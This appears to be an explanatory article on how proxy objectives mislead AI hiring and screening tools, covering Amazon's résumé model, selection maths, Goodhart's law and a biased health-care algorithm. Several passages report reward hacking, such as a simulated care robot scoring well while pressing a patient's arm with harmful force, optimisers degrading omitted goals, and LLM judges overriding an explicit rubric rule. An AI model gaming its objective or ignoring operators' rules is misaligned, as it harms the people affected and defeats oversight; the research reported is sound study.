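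Operators could also let a language model write the criteria. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports that in robotics, rewards written by language models typically far surpass those written by people. The models achieve this by revising a reward after each round of training, and many methods use a benchmark score to guide the revisions. Even so, some robots scored well by doing things nobody wanted. One simulated care robot earned a high score for scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. A vendor's assistant that drafts criteria from a job posting usually has no score for how well the resulting hires will do their jobs.

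### Old job adverts and rejection rules

Many operators begin with the advert for the last person who held the job. Joe Fuller, a professor of management practice at Harvard, explains in *Algorithmic Hiring Needs a Human Face*, published in Communications of the ACM, that employers reuse job descriptions and add to them as roles change, but rarely edit them. Some adverts for retail clerks now ask for an average of 30 skills, although Fuller says only four or five attributes are known to correlate with success. He led a 2021 report on the consequences, *Hidden Workers: Untapped Talent*, produced by Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture. The researchers surveyed 8,000 applicants and 2,250 hiring managers in the United States, Germany and Britain.

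A long list of required skills can exclude most of the good applicants even when every item on it is reasonable. Suppose 95% of competent clerks can show any given skill on a résumé, and each skill is independent of the others. If the tool requires five skills, 77% of competent clerks get through (0.95⁵). If it requires 30, only 21% do (0.95³⁰). Skills tend to go together, so the real loss would be smaller, but an operator who checks the list one line at a time would not notice it.

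Some requirements don't belong on the list. Fuller describes nurses who were turned down because they had no experience of programming a computer, when they only needed to use one. Retail workers who knew inventory management were turned down because they had never cleaned a shop floor. Fuller blames the specification rather than the software, and thinks vendors should challenge what their clients ask for.

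Credentials and employment gaps are common proxies because they are easy to find on a résumé. According to ITPro's *Automated hiring systems are rejecting qualified candidates*, the Harvard report found that most systems use criteria such as a college degree as proxies for skills, work ethic and self-efficacy (the belief that one can do what a task requires). Most also exclude people who don't meet certain criteria, such as having no gap in full-time employment. Fuller says half of American employers would automatically exclude anyone who has been out of work for more than six months.

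This has some logic, since knowledge of software goes out of date. But someone may have been away because of illness, a difficult pregnancy or a parent who needed care, and the tool would register the same eight-month gap in each case. Making the gap a rejection rule also does more damage than giving it a low weight, because then nothing, not even ten years of fault-finding, can make up for eight months away.

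According to HR Dive, the report advises employers to replace such "negative" filters with "affirmative" ones. The tool would search for people with the skills and experience that the core of the job requires, instead of excluding people who lack a degree. This would help the applicant with the gap, but it wouldn't help much if the operator had misjudged the core of the job, because "resolves tickets quickly" is already an affirmative filter.

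The report's best-known figures measure what employers believe about people they never hired, not how many good applicants these rules exclude. In Axios' *Tech's double-edged sword in the job market* (2021), 88% of the employers surveyed believed that qualified candidates for high-skilled jobs were eliminated because they didn't exactly match the job description. For middle-skilled jobs the figure was 94%. These beliefs are still useful evidence, because employers have little reason to exaggerate the faults of their own hiring. The survey also predates the spread of language models. These can recognise a skill in unfamiliar wording, which may have reduced rejections of that kind, but a model given a rule about employment gaps would still apply it.

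Employers keep such rules partly because the results seem to justify them. The average corporate posting attracted about 120 applications in 2010 and about 250 by the time of the report, while only four to six people reached a first interview. Axios notes that when a large pool yields few suitable people, employers conclude that qualified workers are scarce and rely on the software even more.

### Resemblance to past hires

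An operator who doesn't want to write requirements can ask the tool to find more people like those who applied or succeeded before. Amazon tried a version of this starting in 2014. Reuters revealed the project, citing five people who knew about it, in an investigation that Arab News published as *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018). Amazon's team built 500 models for different job functions and locations, and trained each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The models gave applicants between one and five stars.

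Most of the résumés, collected over ten years, came from men. Amazon's tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon made the models neutral to those terms but couldn't be sure they wouldn't discriminate in other ways. The tool also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

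Amazon's project is famous for its gender bias, but its models also learned to give little importance to skills that were common among IT applicants, such as writing computer code. They favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which male engineers used more often. A skill that nearly everyone lists doesn't help a model tell past applicants apart, even if the job requires it, so a model that looks for distinguishing features can overlook the most basic requirement. The Reuters story doesn't identify the outcome the models were supposed to predict, so it is hard to tell whether Amazon chose the wrong criterion or had poor data for a sensible one.

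Amazon's team were specialists, but a non-expert operator can make a similar mistake in a minute by choosing three star agents as examples for the tool to match. Suppose the agents' résumés vary in 40 ways unrelated to their work, and half of the staff have each feature. The chance that all three stars have a given feature is ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight, so on average they will share five of the 40 by coincidence. They might all have worked in hotels, or all play a team sport. Three people are too few for either the operator or the tool to identify which shared features matter.

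Larger samples reduce such coincidences but do not remove a pattern found across the whole workforce. According to Communications of the ACM, a client of an American law firm was vetting a résumé-screening tool in 2018 and found that the tool's ideal candidate was named Jared and played lacrosse. Playing lacrosse might reflect teamwork, but it can also correlate with race and gender.

### Asking for hires when the tool picks interviewees

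An operator can choose a good measure of job performance and still give the tool the wrong task. Most screening tools produce a list of people to interview, but an operator may set one up as if it were choosing whom to hire. Xu and Zhang (2024) show in *Goal Orientation for Fair Machine Learning Algorithms* that the two tasks can require different rankings.

One example compares two imaginary applicants, Alice and Bob. Alice's future performance follows a bell curve centred on 5, with a standard deviation of 1. Bob is harder to judge because his performance is equally likely to follow a curve centred on 3 or one centred on 6, which gives him an average of 4.5. An algorithm choosing a hire should rank applicants by expected performance, E(y | x), where y is performance and x is what the application reveals, so it would rank Alice above Bob.

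Now suppose the employer interviews everyone on the list and turns down anyone whose performance would be below 4.5. The algorithm should then compare applicants by E(y | y ≥ 4.5, x), the expected performance of an applicant who passes the interview. This is 5.5 for Alice and 6.1 for Bob, so the algorithm should prefer Bob. If he turns out to be weak, the employer has only wasted an interview. The fault-fixer whose old employer never counted tickets is similar, because the résumé leaves a lot of uncertainty that an interview could resolve.

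The example depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that the employer has plenty of interview slots. By the same curves, Alice would pass 69% of the time and Bob only 50%, so an employer with few slots might still prefer Alice. The second is that the interviewer always recognises a weak candidate. An interviewer who sometimes misses one would hire some candidates like Bob who turn out to be weak.

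Xu and Zhang are mainly concerned with algorithms that must also limit adverse impact, a substantially lower selection rate for one protected group than for another. The law bars these algorithms from using an applicant's group directly, so they estimate it from the rest of the application. When such an algorithm is choosing hires, it ranks applicants by

f(x) = E(y | x) + λ · Pr(minority | x),

where λ is larger when the fairness requirement is stricter. In one example λ is 10, and the algorithm compares an applicant whose expected performance is 3.68 with another whose expected performance is 6.32. The weaker applicant gets 9.11 and the stronger one 8.89, because the weaker one's application looks more like a minority applicant's. The stronger applicant may well belong to the minority too, in which case the rule has harmed someone it was meant to help. Xu and Zhang argue that an algorithm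 that takes the interview into account can reduce this problem, because it can afford to take a chance on such people.

The researchers tested their version on data based on almost 8,000 employees of a Fortune 500 company. It cut interviewing costs by 11% compared with fairness-aware algorithms while meeting its targets for quality and bias, according to the University of Florida's *To hire the right job candidate, humans and machines should clear up this simple miscommunication*. An employer whose current tool has no fairness constraint may not see the same saving.

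*Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) also finds that the best shortlist depends on how the hiring manager chooses from it. In its simulations, one program drew up a shortlist and another, standing in for the hiring manager, chose from it using different scores. Of the rules tested, the most diverse hires came from combining equal selection with the smallest possible gender gap in the hiring manager's scores. Minimising the gap in the screening tool's scores led to less diverse hires.

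### Stated weights and actual weights

An operator who gives speed a weight of 60 and fault-finding a weight of 40 is reporting what they believe their priorities are. Psychologists can instead estimate priorities from decisions, using a method called policy capturing. They ask a manager to rate a series of applicant profiles in which the qualities vary independently. They then use regression, a statistical technique for separating the effects of several variables, to estimate how much each quality affected the ratings.

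Suppose the support-centre manager rates profiles out of 10. Raising an applicant's speed from 40 to 80, with everything else unchanged, lifts the average rating from 5 to 6. Raising fault-finding by the same amount lifts it from 4 to 7. Fault-finding has three times the effect, so the manager's actual weights are 25 for speed and 75 for fault-finding. Of the two applicants in the earlier example, the first scored 100 for speed and 50 for fault-finding, and the second scored 60 and 100. The stated weights put the first applicant narrowly ahead, but the weights from the manager's ratings put the second ahead by 90 to 62.5.

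The priorities people state can differ from the ones they act on, for ordinary reasons. A recruiter may name conscientiousness as the ideal quality and then spend the interview judging how outgoing the applicant is. Managers may also trust their own impression of a quality from conversation more than a test score for it. A form with only one weight per quality can't record that difference in trust.

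*Consistency and Coherence in Hiring Decisions* (2025) examines the match more directly. Its participants, some from one large company and others from elsewhere, weighted four criteria, including academic performance, and then made choices in two hypothetical hiring scenarios. Comparing people within one company is useful because a large employer may have dozens of operators who weight the criteria differently for the same job. But two scenarios give little information about how one person weights four criteria, so the design is better suited to checking whether people's choices fit the weights they state.

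Hypothetical profiles also leave out some of what recruiters care about at work. *Delegation in Hiring* (2024) used a field experiment to study outside recruiters who screen applicants for employers. When deciding whom to call back, the recruiters put about two-thirds of the weight on what they expected of the employer, and they also considered whether the candidate was likely to accept an offer. An operator who works only from a job description would probably leave out the likelihood of acceptance, or include it as a rule against "overqualified" applicants.

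Policy capturing cannot show that either set of weights is right. It measures only the qualities included in the profiles, and a manager may rate imaginary applicants more carefully than the two-hundredth real applicant. The actual weights may also include preferences that the manager would be embarrassed to type into a form. If the manager favoured graduates of their old college, for example, a tool that copied those weights would favour the same graduates more consistently than the manager did.

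## What a wrong proxy costs

An employer that hires by a proxy usually does better than one that hires at random, but by less than it expects, and sometimes it does worse. How much better or worse it does depends on how closely the tool's score is related to the goal, which testing the tool against the proxy doesn't measure.

### The gain from selecting on a score

Personnel psychologists estimate what a screen is worth with a short formula:

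expected gain in the goal = r × z̄

Here r is the correlation between the score and the goal among applicants, and z̄ is the average standard score of the people selected. A standard score is a person's distance from the average applicant in standard deviations, the usual measure of spread. The gain is the improvement over choosing at random, also in standard deviations. Brogden (1949) gives the reasoning in *A New Coefficient*. If the goal rises in a straight line with the score, the best prediction for each person is r times their standard score, and errors about individuals average out across a group.

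The value of z̄ depends on the selection ratio, the share of applicants who pass the screen. When scores follow a bell curve, z̄ equals the curve's height at the cut-off divided by the selection ratio. This gives 0.1755 / 0.10 = 1.755 for the top 10% of applicants, 0.798 for the top half and 2.665 for the top 1%.

A perfect score would have a correlation of 1 and a gain of 1.755, so r is also the share of the possible gain that the employer gets. Brogden showed how to calculate this share directly when the data don't follow a straight line. In one example, a yes-or-no predictor is used to select 12 people from a group of 51 whose average on the criterion is 4.00. The 12 people selected average 4.91, while the best 12 would have averaged 6.02. The predictor therefore gained 0.91 of a possible 2.02 points, or 45%.

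### When the score is related to the goal only through the proxy

Suppose the scores from the support centre's tool correlate 0.5 with agents' speed, and speed correlates 0.4 with how well agents solve customers' problems. The centre selects the top 10% of applicants. A manager who treats speed as the goal expects a gain of 0.5 × 1.755 = 0.88 standard deviations, and the new agents will be that much faster.

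If the score is related to problem-solving only through speed, its correlation with problem-solving is the product of the two correlations, 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The gain is then 0.20 × 1.755 = 0.35 standard deviations, which is 40% of the improvement the manager expected.

That can turn a profitable purchase into a loss. Suppose the centre hires 20 people a year, an agent one standard deviation above average is worth an extra $10,000 a year, and the tool costs $80,000. By the manager's figures, the new agents should add $175,500 in their first year, $95,500 more than the tool costs. They actually add $70,200, so the centre is $9,800 worse off than if it had chosen agents at random at no cost.

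A more accurate model would help less than the manager might hope. Even if it predicted speed perfectly, the gain in problem-solving would be 0.4 × 1.755 = 0.70, still below the 0.88 the manager thinks the centre already has. The centre could get the same gain with the model's accuracy still at 0.5 if it found a proxy that correlates 0.8 with problem-solving.

### How far the true correlation could be from 0.20

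The figure of 0.20 assumes that among agents who are equally fast, those with higher scores are neither better nor worse at solving problems. There is no particular reason to expect this. R-bloggers' *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least* shows what happens without the assumption by using a partial correlation, p, which is the correlation between two things among people who are equal on a third. For the support centre,

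r = 0.5 × 0.4 + p × √(1 − 0.5²) × √(1 − 0.4²) = 0.20 + 0.79p.

Since p can range from −1 to 1, the score's correlation with problem-solving can range from −0.59 to 0.99. The gain from selecting the top 10% can therefore range from −1.04 to 1.74 standard deviations.

The gain disappears when p is only about −0.25. This could happen if the tool rewards experience in high-volume queues and people who worked in them learned to close tickets early. At +0.25 the gain doubles to 0.70, perhaps because the tool also selects for product knowledge that helps agents with slow, difficult faults. In personnel psychology terms, p is negative when the score reflects contamination in the criterion, and positive when it reflects parts of the goal that the criterion leaves out.

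*When is correlation transitive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proves that both ends of the range are possible. It also shows that 0.20, the product, is the average across all the ways three variables could be related, if each is weighted equally. This makes the product a sensible first guess for someone with no other information, but a manager who has seen agents close tickets early has some. The post also points out that the product shrinks quickly. Social scientists consider a correlation of 0.3 quite strong, but multiplying two of them gives only 0.09.

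The score is certain to correlate positively with the goal only if the squares of the two known correlations add up to more than 1. In the support centre, they add up to 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. Since the score correlates 0.5 with speed, speed would have to correlate more than 0.87 with problem-solving for this to be certain. Measures of job performance rarely correlate that strongly, and the correlation Brown reports between objective and subjective measures is less than half as high.

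Freakonometrics' *Non transitivity of correlation for random vectors in dimension 3* (2012) traces these limits to an exercise that Kendall set in 1948. People still tend to assume that if A is positively correlated with B, and B with C, then A is positively correlated with C. A column on the Good Morning America website gives a counterexample from the New York Yankees, taken from a 2001 article in the American Statistician. Players who hit more triples tended to have more base hits, and players with more base hits tended to hit more home runs. But triples and home runs were not positively correlated, probably because triples favour fast runners and home runs favour strong hitters.

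A curved relationship can reverse the sign even when the score is related to the goal only through the proxy. *Qualitative Evaluation of Associations by the Transitivity of the Association Signs* (2014) shows that a positive sign carries over only under further conditions, such as a straight-line relationship. Suppose slow agents solve 10 problems a day, medium ones 20, and very fast ones 18 because they skim. Half of the applicants get a low score and half a high one:

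| Score | Slow | Medium | Very fast | Problems solved per agent per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 60% | 20% | 17.6 |
| High | 20% | 20% | 60% | 16.8 |

Across all applicants, faster agents solve more problems. High scorers are faster on average but solve fewer problems, because the tool mainly separates medium-speed agents from very fast ones.

This limits what operators can learn by validating a tool against their own proxy. In a validation study, the support centre would find a correlation of 0.5 with speed whether the tool was excellent, nearly useless or harmful for customers. A larger study would measure the 0.5 more precisely but would not narrow the range of possible correlations with problem-solving, which runs from −0.59 to 0.99. To narrow that range, the centre needs evidence about problem-solving itself, ideally for the people whose scores it has.

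A vendor might try to fill the gap with two separate studies, one linking its scores to speed and another linking speed to customer satisfaction. Safer and Watson (2008), in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, worked out which pairs of correlations from different studies guarantee a given result. By the same limits, two equal correlations would each have to be at least 0.77 to guarantee a correlation of even 0.20 between the score and satisfaction.

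### When the proxy works against the goal

Now suppose the tool predicts speed perfectly, but faster applicants tend to do worse work, with a correlation of −0.3 between speed and quality. Selecting the fastest 10% of applicants raises average speed by 1.755 standard deviations and lowers average quality by 0.3 × 1.755 = 0.53 standard deviations. The correlation among current agents may differ from the one among applicants because of range restriction, the narrowing of scores when an employer observes only the people it selected.

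Whether this is a good trade depends on how much the centre cares about quality. If a standard deviation of quality is worth w times as much as a standard deviation of speed, the net result is

1.755 × (1 − 0.3w).

This is zero when w = 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3. If quality counts more than 3.3 times as much as speed, the centre would do better choosing at random. The cut-off affects the size of the gain or loss but not the break-even point. In the table, one unit is the value of one standard deviation of speed.

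| Applicants selected | Change in speed | Change in quality | Net result if quality counts twice as much | Net result if quality counts five times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest 50% | +0.798 | −0.24 | +0.32 | −0.40 |
| Fastest 10% | +1.755 | −0.53 | +0.70 | −0.88 |
| Fastest 1% | +2.665 | −0.80 | +1.07 | −1.33 |

The loss more than triples from the first row to the last as the employer becomes choosier, although being choosier normally helps in hiring. A tool that predicts speed more accurately also increases the loss. If the score correlated only 0.5 with speed, and was related to quality only through speed, every loss in the last column would be half as large. A harmful proxy therefore hurts employers most when they receive many applications and buy an accurate tool.

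Selecting on speed forgoes a gain larger than the loss it causes. If quality is worth five times as much as speed, the tool that selects on speed loses 0.88 units, whereas one that selected the top 10% on quality alone would gain (5 − 0.3) × 1.755 = 8.2 units.

Leaving a quality out of the objective can do far more harm than giving it the wrong weight. Suppose the weights behind the manager's ratings of imaginary applicants, 25 for speed and 75 for fault-finding, reflect the goal, and that the two qualities vary equally among applicants and correlate −0.3. A tool that measured both perfectly but used the manager's stated weights of 60 and 40 would achieve 65% of the possible gain. One that used speed alone would achieve about 3%.

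### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses this problem in AI and lists four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant identified behind Goodhart's law. Two are especially relevant to choosing from a fixed pool of applicants.

"Regressional" Goodhart occurs whenever the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly. A basketball team that drafts on height alone will get players whose height is more exceptional than their basketball ability. The support centre's gain of 0.35 instead of 0.88 is another example. If the employer knows the correlation, it can correct for this by lowering its expectations.

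"Extremal" Goodhart is harder to foresee, because selection moves into a range where the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Agents who close 40 tickets a day may be better than those who close 20, but we can infer little from that about someone who closes 200. The other two mechanisms are causal and adversarial. In the first, raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal because the proxy never caused it. In the second, other people exploit the proxy, as applicants do when they adapt their résumés to the screen.

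*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a form of selection close to shortlisting, in which only the options with the top share α of scores are kept. It examines how the correlation between score and goal among those options changes as α shrinks. It defines weak Goodhart as the case where the correlation approaches zero and strong Goodhart as the case where it turns negative.

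A vanishing correlation can be harmless. Suppose speed correlates 0.4 with problem-solving among all applicants, and both follow bell curves. The correlation falls to 0.18 among the fastest 10% and 0.13 among the fastest 1%. But average problem-solving still rises, from 0.70 standard deviations above the applicants' average in the first group to 1.07 in the second. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) calls this pattern "benign". A manager who looked only at the shortlist might wrongly conclude that speed had stopped mattering.

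Harm is more likely when the gap between proxy and goal has a heavier tail than the goal, meaning that extreme values are more common in the gap. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), stricter selection then goes from useful to useless to harmful as the gap's tail gets heavier. Ticket counts could behave this way, since an agent can solve only so many problems in a day but can close almost any number of tickets. Suppose 1,000 people apply, and five of them report 200 tickets a day because they closed tickets in bulk without reading them. Nobody else reports more than 70. The five make up 5% of a shortlist of 100, half of a shortlist of 10, and all of a shortlist of five.

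A system that acts on the world can break a correlation more thoroughly than a hiring screen can. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) simulated self-driving cars that share the road with human drivers. In ordinary traffic, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. When they trained the cars to maximise average speed, the correlation broke down and commutes took longer than under ordinary driving. They found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic policy and blood-sugar control.

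Laidlaw and colleagues also set a stricter standard than Brogden did. They count a proxy as failing when optimising it gives a worse result than the base policy, the behaviour that made the proxy look reasonable. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same standard. For an employer, the equivalent of a base policy is usually the way it hired before. A tool that correlates 0.20 with problem-solving beats choosing at random, but it would be worse than a centre's own recruiters if their judgements had correlated 0.30.

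Their remedy is to penalise a system for departing from the base policy, more heavily when the proxy is weakly correlated with the goal. The closest equivalent in hiring would be a loose cut-off. If the manager is unsure about speed, the tool could remove only the bottom fifth of applicants and let recruiters choose among the rest as before. This would limit both the gain and the damage, but leave recruiters with far more résumés to read.

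### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world but can give a robot an objective that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so past a certain point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

Their main example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The service's value is the sum of these four, and their squares can total at most 100. The designers can't easily measure diversity or well-being, so they tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement.

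Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 16, and none can fall below zero. The system first raises revenue and engagement, and might pass through the best possible state, where all four are at 5 and the total is 20. Anyone who evaluated it at that point would think it a success. But its objective still improves if it takes more from diversity and well-being, so it continues until those two reach 0 and revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

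Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, optimizing any objective that omits something the person values eventually leaves that person worse off, with no limit on how much worse. Roughly, the conditions are that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall very low. They hold, for example, when each attribute becomes less valuable or harder to increase as its level rises.

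The theorem doesn't show that an incomplete hiring objective must end in disaster. A screen chooses among existing applicants, and selecting the faster ones doesn't make their work worse. If fast applicants also tend to do good work, the centre can leave quality out and still gain. The model applies better to a centre that also manages its staff by ticket counts, since agents have limited time and can take it from careful work to close more tickets.

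Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to have the robot leave the omitted attributes as they are. In hiring, this might mean requiring everyone on the shortlist to meet a minimum standard of quality, then ranking them on speed. But the centre would need a way to measure quality, and if it had one, it could simply add quality to the objective. They themselves consider it difficult to protect a large and unknown set of attributes.

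The other remedy is to update the objective regularly. The person tells the robot to improve the attributes that currently matter most, lets it make a limited change, then revises the objective based on the result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can guarantee an improvement if the robot wastes no resources and changes things slowly enough for the person to react. An employer could hire in small batches and reconsider the settings after each one. But agents may take months to show how well they solve problems, and by then a large centre may have hired several more batches.

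A proxy that includes the right goal can still fail if it also rewards a step on the way there. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that must pass through an intermediate state to reach its final goal, and then spend a very long time back at the start. If the objective gives the intermediate state even a twentieth of the final reward, the agent maximizes its total reward under that objective by staying there forever. Speed is also only a means for the support centre, but giving it slightly too much weight has a much milder effect, because the tool scores each applicant only once.

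### Adding the employer's priorities at the wrong stage

An operator who knows exactly what the employer wants can still get a worse tool by building those priorities into its training. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) studied models that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Missing a case can be fatal, while a false alarm is mostly an inconvenience, so developers often train such models with a heavier penalty for missed cases. The researchers weighted pneumonia cases 99 times as heavily as other classes.

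They compared this with training the model without weights and applying the 99-to-1 preference to its predictions afterwards, and trained each version five times. On average, the version with weights applied afterwards had a 7.0% lower weighted loss, the measure of error that the other version was trained to minimise. Its final classifications also scored 5.8% higher on the weighted objective.

Autor and colleagues explain this by separating learning to tell cases apart from choosing what to do about them. A model trained with 99-to-1 weights should predict about 92% for a patient with a 10% chance of pneumonia and about 99% for one with a 50% chance. Because these predictions are nearly the same, the model gains little during training by learning to distinguish the two patients, even though the weights are right for deciding whom to flag.

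They found lower weighted loss in every other task they tried, including three more lung and heart conditions and two sets of everyday images. The improvement ranged from 1.4% for infiltration, a kind of shadow on the lung, to 27% for pictures of cats. The final classifications improved less, and for two of the conditions they did not improve at all. Autor and colleagues also accept that weighted training might be better where the early stages of learning are very easy.

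None of these tasks involved hiring. The finding concerns models that learn from outcomes, so it has little bearing on a tool that follows written requirements. For a tool that does learn from outcomes, it is a reason to predict speed and lasting fixes separately, as accurately as possible, and then apply the employer's weights when ranking applicants. The employer could then change the weights without retraining anything. This wouldn't correct a wrong criterion, since the researchers assumed that the doctors wanted 99 to 1.

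### The measured cost in health care

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had access to a commercial algorithm's predictions, inputs and objective, as well as data on what later happened to people. Researchers rarely get all of this. American hospitals and insurers use such algorithms to find patients who need extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, these tools assess about 200 million people a year.

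The algorithm was supposed to find people with complex health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict the cost of their care. Cost is a reasonable proxy, since sicker people generally need more care and insurers record everyone's costs. It also fitted one of the programme's aims, saving money. Other developers, including non-profit hospitals and universities, had made the same choice.

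The researchers studied 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median risk score, subsequent costs were $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. Anyone who validated the algorithm against cost, its proxy, would have found little wrong.

But at the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. The algorithm correctly predicted that less money would be spent on these patients, and so ranked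 them as needing less help. In a simulation that closed the gap in health, the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers then trained three new models, changing only the label, which is the outcome a model learns to predict. The table shows the results for the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
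|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Brogden's measure applies here too. A random 3% of patients would have about 3% of the chronic conditions. The model trained on costs improved on this by 7.5 percentage points, and the model trained on conditions by 11.8. The cost proxy therefore achieved about 64% of the gain that the same data and method could deliver on this measure of health. The change in who got help was larger, with the share of Black patients nearly doubling when the model was trained on conditions instead of costs.

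Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the manufacturer, which confirmed them on its own data from 3.7 million patients. Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and left the rest of the system alone. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

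Doctors made the final decision about many patients but corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, while choosing the ones with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

Counting chronic conditions is also a proxy, since it doesn't show who would benefit most from the programme. The 84% measures a reduction in bias, not an improvement in anyone's health. But the study shows that a sensible-looking proxy can pass the usual accuracy tests and still direct help to the wrong people, and that replacing the proxy can matter more than improving the model.

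Obermeyer and colleagues note that hiring algorithms have a similar weakness, because they predict employment decisions or supervisors' ratings, which racial and gender bias can affect. But an employer would find it harder to repeat their study. The hospital had health records for patients whether or not they joined the programme, while an employer has no comparable records for the applicants it rejects.

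## How language models carry out an operator's instructions

A hiring tool's objective can differ from the operator's goal even when the operator has described that goal correctly. Suppose the support-centre manager realises that speed was the wrong thing to ask for and rewrites the prompt to list experience with unfamiliar faults, clear written English and willingness to work weekends, which is exactly what the centre wants. The language model still has to apply those requirements to each résumé. It may weigh them differently from the manager or overlook one, and its answer can depend on whether the software requires a score or a yes or no.

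### Weights the operator never set

The new prompt determines which of two applicants is better only if one of them meets every requirement that the other meets. If one writes well but can't work weekends, and the other can work weekends but writes badly, the model has to choose. Such conflicts will be common. Suppose a prompt has ten requirements and half of the applicants meet each one, independently of the others. One applicant will meet everything the other does in only 11% of pairs (2 × 0.75¹⁰ − 0.5¹⁰). The true share is probably higher, because real applicants who meet one requirement are more likely to meet the rest, but the model still has to resolve many conflicts that the operator left open.

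Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, estimated the weights that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave to freelancers' attributes when the prompt specified none. They work at Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers, and used its data to pick realistic values for attributes such as experience, skills, daily rate and reputation. They built a profile for every combination of values, 10,800 in all, paired each with 16 versions of a brief for a web developer, and asked the model to rate the probability of hiring from 0 to 10. They then estimated the weights from these ratings by regression, as psychologists do for managers' decisions in policy capturing.

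| Difference from a well-matched, well-reviewed freelancer | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Less experience than the brief asks for | −2.25 |
| No completed projects on the platform | −1.2 |
| A distant skill (Angular instead of Node.js) | −0.7 |
| Daily rate above or below the client's €400 | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Prefers remote work when the job is on site | −0.5 |
| A closely related skill (NestJS instead of Node.js) | −0.3 |
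| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| More experience than the brief asks for | +0.07 |

The scores had a standard deviation of only 1.3, so the first two penalties are large. The sample brief describes five years of experience as "preferred", yet having less lowered the score more than anything else. The brief doesn't mention reputation. By these figures, a newcomer to Malt with the right skills would lose 1.2 points and rank below an established freelancer with the wrong framework, who would lose 0.7. Clients did not choose this ranking, though some would agree with it.

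The penalty for a low daily rate is harder to defend. Gemini's stated reason was that a cheap freelancer might lack experience, but each profile listed years of experience, and the penalty applied to experienced and inexperienced freelancers alike. A client who wanted good value would have got a tool that scored freelancers lower for charging less.

Gemini also weighted criteria differently depending on the brief. For remote contracts it put more weight on skills, experience and reputation, and for large companies it penalized missing experience more. Hoffmann and colleagues tested only one model, which is now old, and worked in French. They point out that asking for a "hiring probability" may have produced scores that partly reflected whether the freelancer would accept. When they repeated the test with writers of search-engine content, feminine names lost points on average, which hadn't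 happened with developers.

Different models give the same qualification different weights. Roy and colleagues removed evidence of one required qualification at a time from a backend software engineer's résumé. By their estimates, removing evidence of database skills lowered the applicant's score by about 20 points out of 100 with GPT-OSS-120B but only 4 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Removing evidence of automated testing lowered the score by 4 points with the first model and raised it by 2 with the second. The job description listed both qualifications as required, and an operator reading it would have had no reason to expect either result.

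Models can largely agree on how two texts differ and still disagree about which is better. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 language models compare 50,013 pairs of chatbot answers, first overall and then on 87 attributes such as clarity and detail. Even when two models chose different answers overall, they agreed on about 86% of attribute comparisons. The researchers then estimated how much each attribute influenced each model's choices. These weights were stable within a model but differed considerably between models. For example, empathy influenced Gemma 3 27B's choices more than correctness did.

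Listing the criteria in the prompt didn't let the researchers control how much weight each one received. With one small model, a written list of six criteria brought the model's choices closer to the target but moved its estimated weights further away. None of these texts were résumés, but an operator's requirements are the same kind of list.

An explicit rule may not stop a model from making a choice that the operator's criteria leave open. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) describes an experiment in which models judged pairs of answers with exact pass or fail marks on five criteria. The rule allowed a winner only if it was at least as good on every criterion and better on one. Models sometimes picked a winner when neither answer met that rule. In 577 cases they did so regardless of which answer came first, and they always chose the one that passed more criteria, although the rule banned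 that method.

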